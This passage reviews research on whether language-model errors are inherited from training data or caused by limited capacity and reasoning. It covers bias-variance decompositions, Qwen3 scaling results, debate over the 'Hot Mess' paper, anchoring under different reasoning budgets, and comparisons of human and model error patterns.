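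A few invented models show why bias can't be treated as the inherited part of the error and variance as the part due to limited capacity. The first two imitate corpora in which 60% of the answers are wrong.

| Model | Source of its errors | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one shared wrong answer on 60% of attempts | Data | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Copies six scattered wrong answers, 10% each | Data | 0.42 | 0.78 | 65% |
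| Can't do the problem and always takes the same bad shortcut | Capacity | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Can't do the problem and guesses among four options | Capacity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

A model that has perfectly learned inconsistent text will give inconsistent answers, and a model limited by capacity may fail the same way every time.

Hägele and colleagues also measure bias and variance differently from statisticians, who normally estimate variance by retraining a model many times with new random seeds or new samples of data. They instead ask one trained model the same question repeatedly, so a mistake caused by the random seed of that training run counts as bias if the model keeps making it.

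#### Qwen3 on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice set covering graduate-level science. Each model answered every question three times with each of ten sets of examples in the prompt. The researchers sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so length is a reasonable measure of how hard a question is for these models. But it matches human judgements of difficulty poorly. For three frontier models, reasoning length was about the same across GPQA's three hardest categories.

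Accuracy rose with model size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

The difference comes from how fast bias and variance fall as models grow. Each roughly follows a power law, N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and a larger α means a faster fall. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias.

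For example, suppose bias² and variance start out equal, with invented exponents of α = 0.5 for bias² and α = 0.2 for variance. In a model ten times larger, bias² falls to 32% of its original value and variance to 63%. Total error falls by about half, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Bias fell steadily in every group, which is the most useful result here for finding where errors come from. If many of the consistent mistakes were inherited, bias should eventually stop falling, because a better fit to the text would preserve them. Its continued fall suggests that limited capacity causes most of the consistent errors on these exams. The evidence is weak, though, because the models cover a limited range of sizes, they didn't all have the same fine-tuning, and neither exam singles out popular misconceptions.

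Hägele and colleagues repeated the test on two other families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

#### Reasoning length, budgets and ensembles

Error-incoherence was more strongly linked to reasoning length than to model size. In Qwen3 and three 2025 frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), errors were less consistent on questions that took longer reasoning. At a given length, all sizes of Qwen3 had almost the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate. The pattern also held for software tasks, where Hägele and colleagues counted the model's actions and recorded which tests its code passed.

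Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. To control for differences in difficulty between questions, they split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, but about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. The cause may be the question rather than the model, because short plausible arguments may lead to only one or two of the options while longer ones can lead to any of them.

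By contrast, deliberately raising the reasoning budget, a developer-provided setting for how much a model may reason, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every frontier model but Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes, though developers don't publish how the settings work.

Averaging several answers, known as *ensembling*, lowered it much more. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change, as theory predicts.

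Ensembling doesn't separate the two sources of error either. Averaging eight attempts from the model that copies one shared wrong answer reduces its variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and leaves its bias² at 0.72. Error-incoherence falls from 40% to 8%, even though the variance that was removed and the bias that remains both came from the data.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues controlled the training data completely by generating it with a program. The program starts at a random point and moves in small steps of fixed length towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl is 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, so the local slope does not reliably show the direct route. The program made 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. The positions and steps, written out as digits, came to about 4.5 billion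 tokens.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and all trained on this dataset. In the test, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions throughout. Here bias measures how far the average end point is from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measures how widely the end points scatter around their average. Because the models used greedy decoding, a given starting point always led to the same end point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, whereas in the exam results it comes from repeated attempts at one question.

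Prediction loss fell with model size along a clear power law. Bias and variance also fell, but bias fell much more steeply, so error-incoherence rose with size. Larger models followed the correct path for longer. Smaller models strayed from it and stalled, which also stopped their variance from growing.

Every step in the training data is one the optimiser took, so apart from rounding, the models had no wrong steps to copy. They were still biased, the small ones most of all. This clean-data control shows that limited capacity alone can produce consistent errors.

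The experiment has no version with planted errors, but one would be easy to add. The program could generate runs that head towards a point some distance from the true bottom of the bowl. A large model should learn to reach this false target reliably, so its variance would become small and its bias would level off at the distance between the two points. A small model would probably miss both points.

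In their discussion, Hägele and colleagues make a related distinction by writing bias as the sum of the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. The second part is close to a data-inherited error. They expect it to dominate when the objective is badly chosen, because the first part and the variance should both approach zero as models become more capable. They believe it played no meaningful role in their tasks. This is true by construction for the optimiser, but less obvious for general-knowledge questions put to models that learned from human writing. The split also does not identify inherited inconsistency, which counts as variance.

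### Objections and replies

The paper drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, mostly about what it implies for the risks of advanced AI, though some of the objections are also relevant to the source of errors. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), argued that the results on model size were mixed at best. On MMLU and GPQA, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

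Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that two of the three settings in its main comparison show a robust rise with intelligence. But one is the optimiser experiment, and the other is a survey in which a handful of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Only the third setting, where the results were mixed, measures errors on real questions. Sohl-Dickstein also called the relationship complex, and the evidence supports the weaker claim he defended, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

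RobertM's second objection is that the small models' bias in the optimiser experiment came from a lack of ability, so it isn't evidence about models that can do a task but tend to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what the distinction meant, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency. The distinction does seem to matter in this experiment. A model that stalls because it is too small and a model that moves towards a false target both have bias, but only the first would improve with more parameters.

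The measure is also a ratio, so it can be high when there is hardly any error. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error is tiny but almost entirely incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the measure is separate from the overall error rate, apologised for sloppy passages in the paper's blog post, and revised the post. In it, Hägele and colleagues now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call the link between incoherence and longer tasks their most robust finding.

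Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure lumps together models that lose track of information they were given, models that never look for the information they need, and models with flawed values. It has no data but proposes a test. Experimenters would rerun a failed attempt with the relevant information repeated just before the decision and see whether the model now gets it right. If it does, the original failure was probably due to a limit on how well the model uses a long text, regardless of the failure's bias and variance.

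## Giving a fixed model more time to reason

Inference compute is easier to isolate than model size because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question at several reasoning budgets. The parameters and everything the model learned from its data stay the same. The experiment needs no training, so it is cheap even with a large commercial model.

If an error disappears when the model reasons for longer, the model had learned enough to avoid it, and too little computation probably caused it. An error that remains is harder to interpret, because the model may still have too few parameters or too little training. Cognitive biases suit this design because psychologists have a theory of how one of them, anchoring, should change with thinking time.

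### Anchoring as stopping early

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the African share of the United Nations' members was above or below the number on the wheel. People then gave their own estimates, which were too high after a high number and too low after a low one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the given number, the anchor, and adjust away from it too little.

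Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) argued that stopping short can be rational. Each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before. In a simplified version of their account, the total cost of an estimate after *t* adjustments is

cost = e·d·rᵗ + c·t,

where d is the distance from the anchor to the best estimate, r is the share of that distance left after each adjustment, e is the cost of being wrong by one unit, and c is the cost of one adjustment. The first term shrinks by a constant proportion while the second rises steadily, so eventually another adjustment costs more than it saves.

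Suppose an estimate starts at an anchor 10 minutes off, each adjustment removes 20% of the remaining error, and the score drops by 10 points per minute of final error. If each adjustment also deducts 3 points, the best score comes from making nine adjustments, which leaves the estimate 1.3 minutes off. If each deducts 6 points, the best score comes from making six, which leaves it 2.6 minutes off. A smaller penalty for time spent adjusting should therefore reduce bias, and a language model that worked this way should anchor less when it has a larger reasoning budget.

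*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested the theory on people. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, using the timetable and ten past departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second of thought, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. One experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, let people choose their own starting points. In the other, 43 participants first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how much of the distance from the starting point to the true delay their estimates covered.

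| Condition | Own starting point | Given anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |

People adjusted further when there was no penalty for taking time and when errors were penalized, as the theory predicts. Adjustment stayed well short of 100% even in the best condition, both because of anchoring and because the actual delays were partly random, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the delays did.

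Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, got a different result with much larger rewards. They offered students in Nairobi either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer, the larger sum being more than a typical participant's monthly income. The students derived an obviously irrelevant anchor of about 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. The larger reward made them spend 24% longer, but with either reward, raising the anchor by 10 raised their estimates by about 5. Enke and colleagues reject the resource-rational model because of this result, although their data can't rule out that the larger reward reduced anchoring by up to about a third.

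The larger reward did help with the bat-and-ball problem and a similar puzzle; correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a tempting answer that is easy to disprove, but doesn't give them a method they lack. Evidence on tired people is also mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that waking people at night did not make them anchor more, though it cites an earlier experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less. So a bias can persist when people think longer, even if they didn't copy it from anyone, and the same could be true of models.

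### Six biases at four reasoning budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran a similar test on language models, using 30 management scenarios from a published benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version that adds something irrelevant, such as an anchor. The model answers by choosing an option on a 7- or 11-point scale, and the bias score is

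score = k(T − C) / (n − 1),

where C and T are the average options chosen over ten attempts at the control and treatment versions, n is the number of options, and k (1 or −1) again makes human-like biases positive. A model that averages option 4.0 without a high anchor and 5.6 with one, on the 11-point scale, scores 0.16.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, counting Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning as two, and made 12,350 calls in all. The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The table shows the average number they used.

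| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning-token limit eightfold made Claude Haiku 4.5 reason only 42% longer. GPT-5.1 accepts a general effort level instead of a token limit, and all three positive limits translated to the same level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest positive limit and kept reasoning even when the limit was 0. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model actually used. The no-reasoning results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had to come from sibling models with different parameters, so only the Claude and GPT-5.1 results compare the same model with and without reasoning.

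Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the absolute size of the bias rose by 0.003 per doubling of reasoning tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. In GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.008, which is statistically significant but effectively compares no reasoning with about 117 tokens of it. Across the four families, bias was 0.031 larger with reasoning than without (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Reasoning of these lengths therefore looks unlikely to reduce the typical bias of around 0.25 by more than 0.01 on average.

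Ignoring the direction of a score turns random variation into apparent bias. If a model's answers on the 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an unbiased model given ten attempts at each version will appear to have an average bias of about 0.05. If longer reasoning made answers more variable, that could have hidden a reduction in the real bias. This seems unlikely, because larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence in most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested.

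The average scores for each bias, with their directions, were as follows.

| Bias | The human pattern | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Choices depend on whether the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
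| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | People put more into a failing plan because they chose it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. Its average score was 1.89 times the standard deviation of the individual scores (effect size d = 1.89). But all of those scores come from the same five scenarios, so d is a better measure of the effect's size than of its certainty. When Kraishan treated only the scenarios as independent, anchoring (p = .037) and framing (p = .010) differed reliably from zero, and the other four biases did not.

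Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring scenarios. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Ten scenarios with the same average and spread would have given a p-value of about .005, so a fairly small replication could show whether the reduction is real. Kraishan contrasts this result with the finding that extra reasoning did not reduce anchoring. The contrast is weak because a reduction as small as 0.015 from longer reasoning could easily have gone undetected.

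No model in the experiment is newer than late 2025, and the average length of reasoning never exceeded about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. A stronger replication would use current models, many more scenarios per bias, and settings that make the same model reason for very different lengths.

### Why more reasoning might change nothing

A data-inherited bias could well survive longer reasoning. Human writing contains many estimates that stay close to a number just mentioned, and a model that predicts text well may learn this pattern. Its reasoning comes from the same learned probabilities as its answers, so extra tokens may just repeat the pattern. Most of the plausible falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted also survived longer reasoning. Their experiment shows that inherited errors can persist, but it doesn't rule out other causes when an error persists.

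Alternatively, the model may not use the extra tokens to correct the bias. In the resource-rational account, more time means more adjustments, but a language model can use 600 tokens to summarise the scenario and defend its first estimate. Kraishan counted reasoning tokens but did not analyse their content. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes token count as a coarse measure of computation and reports that, in two GPT-OSS models, changing the reasoning budget did not change how closely the models' effort tracked people's.

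Experimenters could test this explanation by keeping the number of tokens fixed and changing their content. One prompt would ask for reasons the true value might be far from the anchor, and another would ask for an equally long summary of the scenario. If only the first reduced anchoring, the model's usual reasoning probably omits a step the model can perform. The result still wouldn't show where the bias came from, because the prompt might steer the model away from a copied pattern, as the algebra prompt may have done in the puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues. Separating those possibilities would require changing the training data.

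Lieder and colleagues point out that people may also treat the anchoring number in a question as a hint about the answer. A model with little information about the quantity could reasonably do the same, and longer reasoning would give it no reason to ignore the number.

### Biases opposite to the human ones

A model that only imitated people's choices would show all six biases in the human direction. In Kraishan's experiment, all seven models leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. Simple imitation can't explain these reversals, though only the one on framing is statistically secure. The original benchmark study had found mostly human-like biases in earlier models, and Kraishan can't tell whether the newer models or the different scoring method explains the change.

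The training data may still be responsible. Many texts explain these biases and warn against them, and fine-tuning may reward answers that sound rational, so a model could learn to overcorrect. That would still be a data-inherited error, even though no person in the data made it. Kraishan hypothesizes that fine-tuning leads to overcorrection. A good test would be to compare the same models before and after fine-tuning.

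The loss aversion result may not be an error. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised expected value would also show the reversed pattern on these choices. If so, zero isn't the right score for an unbiased model, and some of the −0.586 reflects correct reasoning.

### When longer reasoning helps

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, concluded that reasoning reduces anchoring. They had pairs of models haggle over 161 products from an online marketplace, and in some runs told the seller to open with a high price. A buyer scores 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price the researchers counted as acceptable. The table shows how many points lower each buyer scored when the seller was told to open high.

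| Buyer | Not warned of the tactic | Warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ resisted the anchor better than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, while o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of inference compute. QwQ is Qwen2.5 with further training, and both reasoning models got better prices even when the seller wasn't told to open high. The extra training could have improved their bargaining regardless of how long they reasoned.

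The benefit of reasoning on factual questions depends on what the model has learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models at different reasoning lengths on three sets of factual questions, with no access to outside sources. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve most models' accuracy. For example, o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

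Zhao and colleagues explain this with a standard result from information theory, which implies that processing a model's outputs can't add information about the answer that the model lacks. For a question with m equally likely answers, they show that

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m,

where I measures how much information the trained model holds about the answer, and declining to answer counts as an error. If the model has learned nothing about someone's birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. (Guessing at random would fail 99.7% of the time.) The formula doesn't separate a fact missing from the data from a fact that false statements displaced, so a flat accuracy curve could mean either.

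Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on a set of hard research questions. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. They describe the model as limited by computation when it has the tool and by information when it doesn't. But a model that works longer with a search tool can also run more searches, so some of the gain may come from new information rather than better use of what it already had.

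Accuracy can also rise with the token budget simply because a larger budget lets the model finish its reasoning. Gemini 2.5's score on one set of questions rose by more than 6 percentage points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget often cut its reasoning off. Wrong answers can also become more common because the model declines fewer questions. On the same set, gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers at higher effort, but 95% of the new ones were to questions it had previously declined to answer. Counting only wrong answers would make this increase in guessing look like a loss of knowledge.

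Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, tested whether reasoning changes a model's first answer. They had two Qwen models answer each question immediately and then again after full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept 26% of its initially wrong answers. On MuSR, which asks about long stories, it kept 62%. The other model, ten times larger, kept similar shares, 32% and 59%. MuSR questions offer fewer options, so a wrong answer is more likely to recur by chance, and the difference between the two tests may be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

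Asking the same model many times and taking the most common answer is another way to spend inference compute. Shen and Yao show that its success depends on

margin = p − κ(1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that are right and κ is the share of the wrong answers that agree on the most popular one. If 40% of a model's answers are right and all its wrong answers agree, the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and taking more samples makes the vote more certain to be wrong. If the wrong answers divide evenly among six alternatives, the margin is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and more samples help. This is the difference between coherent and random errors again, but a model's own limits can also make its wrong answers agree.

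Shen and Yao found that wrong answers agreed far more often than they would if they were spread evenly. However, they measured agreement only on questions where the vote had failed. Votes fail mostly when wrong answers agree, so the figures overstate how concentrated errors are in general.

Longer reasoning can introduce errors. Shen and Yao compared answers that Qwen3-8B gave partway through its reasoning with its final answers, and had the model choose between the two when they differed. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. A shortage of reasoning time can't explain these errors, because the model had the right answer before it finished reasoning.

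## Comparing model errors with human errors

Researchers can compare model errors with human errors without training anything, by giving people and models the same questions. If both make similar errors, the model may have copied human mistakes, since language models learn mostly from human writing. But the errors may also be similar because some questions are hard for anyone, or because a model with limited computation takes the same shortcut as a person with limited time.

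### How often two respondents fail together

Two good students will agree on most exam questions without copying, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to correct for this. Suppose two respondents have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated. The share of questions that both get right or both get wrong should then be

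expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares the observed share with this expectation:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It is 0 when the two fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose two respondents each get 80 out of 100 questions right. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. In this case they share 10 of their 20 errors, compared with the 4 they would be expected to share by chance.

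Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two respondents are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. In the example, that share is 37.5%.

The same result can also arise without copying. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions are easy enough that both respondents always get them right, and each respondent has an independent 50% chance of answering each of the 40 harder questions correctly. Each then gets about 20 wrong, they share about 10 errors, and κ is again 0.375.

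Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Agreement in errors (κ) was 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system scored 0.71 with each other. The participants hadn't learned their mistakes from one another, so their agreement must come from similar eyesight, similar habits and the difficulty of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

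A low κ can also be misleading. If a model is 95% accurate and people are 60% accurate, κ can't exceed about 0.15, even if people make all of the model's errors. This problem matters more as models become more accurate than people. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

### Allowing for difficulty

An obvious remedy is to estimate how hard each question is and see whether any agreement remains. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did this for agreement between language models. They used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is

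Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the respondent's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong respondents from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They fitted it to the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions. Earlier methods that ignored difficulty had found strong excess agreement between the models. Once the formula included difficulty, most of that excess disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

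The correction can also remove too much. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, though these models probably share much of their design and training data. If all of them missed a question, the formula counted it as hard. The excess agreement reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

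Human error rates measure a question's difficulty without relying on the models being tested. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected these rates for 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's national college entrance exam, which about half a million students take each year. The rates left most of the variation in models' average accuracy across questions unexplained. They accounted for 27% of it when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length.

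Two models with similar accuracy can also differ quite a lot in how their performance relates to human difficulty. Reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to human level mainly on questions that students found hard. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more on questions that students found easy.

Human error rates can't distinguish errors a model copied from its training data and errors caused by difficulty, because students may fail a question through a common misconception or through the question's complexity. Adjusting for the human error rate removes both effects. A better measure of difficulty would come from the problem itself, such as the number of steps in its shortest known solution.

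### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answers were given. If a person and a model both miss 27 × 15, the question may just be hard. If both answer 395 instead of 405, difficulty alone doesn't explain the match. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu and Bikakis (2024) proposed *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two respondents choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

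Such agreement is stronger evidence of a common source, but that source may be a shortcut. Both respondents could have reached 395 by making the same carrying error. The best evidence for copying is a shared answer that no natural shortcut produces, such as the same misprinted date.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used records of how students answered 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, reached 59%. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%.

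It is unclear how human-like these figures are without a comparison with individual students. In an illustration from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. A random student from those who answered wrongly would then have chosen the most common wrong option 46% of the time, not far below the small model's rate. Test writers also design wrong options to match likely mistakes, so a respondent who makes such a mistake independently will find the resulting answer among the options.

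A faulty answer key can also create shared "errors" by marking correct answers as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in 15 models making rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. The key was therefore not the main cause of the shared errors, though the correlations don't identify what the main cause was.

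### Wrong rules in grid puzzles

Shared wrong answers are more informative when a respondent can give almost any answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell.

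The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 participants. After removing near misses, blank grids and copies of the puzzle's own grids, LeGris and colleagues were left with 6,261 different wrong answers from people. They collected another 4,166 from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

They then looked for a rule behind each wrong answer:

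1. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. A language model saw the program and the wrong answer, and proposed changes to up to two, four or eight lines.
3. A computer ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, and changing how the program selects the shape reproduces that answer. The method reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts by humans and 52% to 63% of those by models, depending on the model and its effort setting.

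#### Simpler rules and partial rules

The programs behind human errors were simpler than the correct ones. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, they had 19.1% fewer lines on average. Part of this difference comes from the method, whose edits can replace lines or make them redundant but can't lengthen the program. To measure that part, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and the programs shrank by 5.2%. The remaining 13.9 percentage points are their estimate of how much people simplify.

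This control is probably too lenient. An edited program must still work to reproduce a correct answer, but many edits that break a program also make some of its lines redundant. Running the procedure on wrong answers produced by random edits would be a stricter test.

About 21% of the human errors that the method could reproduce came from programs that worked on some but not all of the puzzle's examples, like the rule about the rightmost shape. Another 1.7% are arguably not errors, because they came from programs that worked on every example and differed only on the test grid.

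The models showed the same tendencies to different degrees. The table's accuracy figures cover all 400 puzzles the models attempted, and its other figures cover only the 56 puzzles that people and every model setting got wrong at least once.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Shortening beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3% |
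| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |

The three GPT-OSS rows are the most useful because they have the same parameters and training data. With less reasoning, the model's wrong rules became simpler. The flaw in the control can't easily explain this trend, since the errors from all three settings went through the same procedure. Rules that fitted only some of the examples were rarest at low effort, where they made up 20% of the reproduced errors, compared with 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. A stronger model seems more likely to find a rule that explains part of the evidence and stop there.

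#### Telling the two groups apart

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, using the operations that each program added or removed. They measured the classifiers' performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error from the same puzzle. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On the 56 shared puzzles, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69.

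The AUC for distinguishing model errors from human errors was 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort. For the two settings that were more accurate than people, it was 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. The errors of these stronger settings may be more human-like, but there were also far fewer of them, which makes any difference harder to detect. The differences detected were small. For example, the programs behind model errors were two to three times as likely to contain an added arithmetic step.

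#### Limits or copying

The models are unlikely to have copied most of these errors from text, because people publish few wrong solutions to grid puzzles. The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that the errors come from limited computation. LeGris and colleagues compare the pattern to *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

The evidence that people and models have the same limits is weaker. They tended to fail on different puzzles, and their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34. Success rates in the four model settings correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82, though three of those settings used the same model. Any limited search would probably find simple rules before complicated ones, so simplification isn't a distinctively human trait. A model could also have learned a general preference for simple explanations from human writing, which would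 count as inherited even if the wrong answers were new.

About half of the wrong answers remain unexplained and may be of a different kind. Errors that add an unnecessary complication to the correct rule are hard to reproduce with this method, so the errors it does reproduce probably make both groups appear to simplify more than they do.

### One-word changes to everyday problems

Models have more opportunity to copy human errors about everyday situations, because human writing often describes such situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 short problems about causes and effects and gave them to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Changing "stove" to "table" in the first sentence makes "colder" the correct answer, but both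 people and models often missed this.

People averaged 71% accuracy, while Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61%. Across 22 groups of problems, the model's preference for the correct answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. Because this was the best match among many models, the correlation overstates how closely a typical model resembles people.

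Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of participants another try, later in the same session, at the problems they had missed. People were several times more likely to miss a problem if they had missed it before, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Irrelevant details could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said the same of the stew. Such substitutions also affected the models' answers, which predicted people's answers even after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for the frequency of the word sequences and their surprisal under a small language model.

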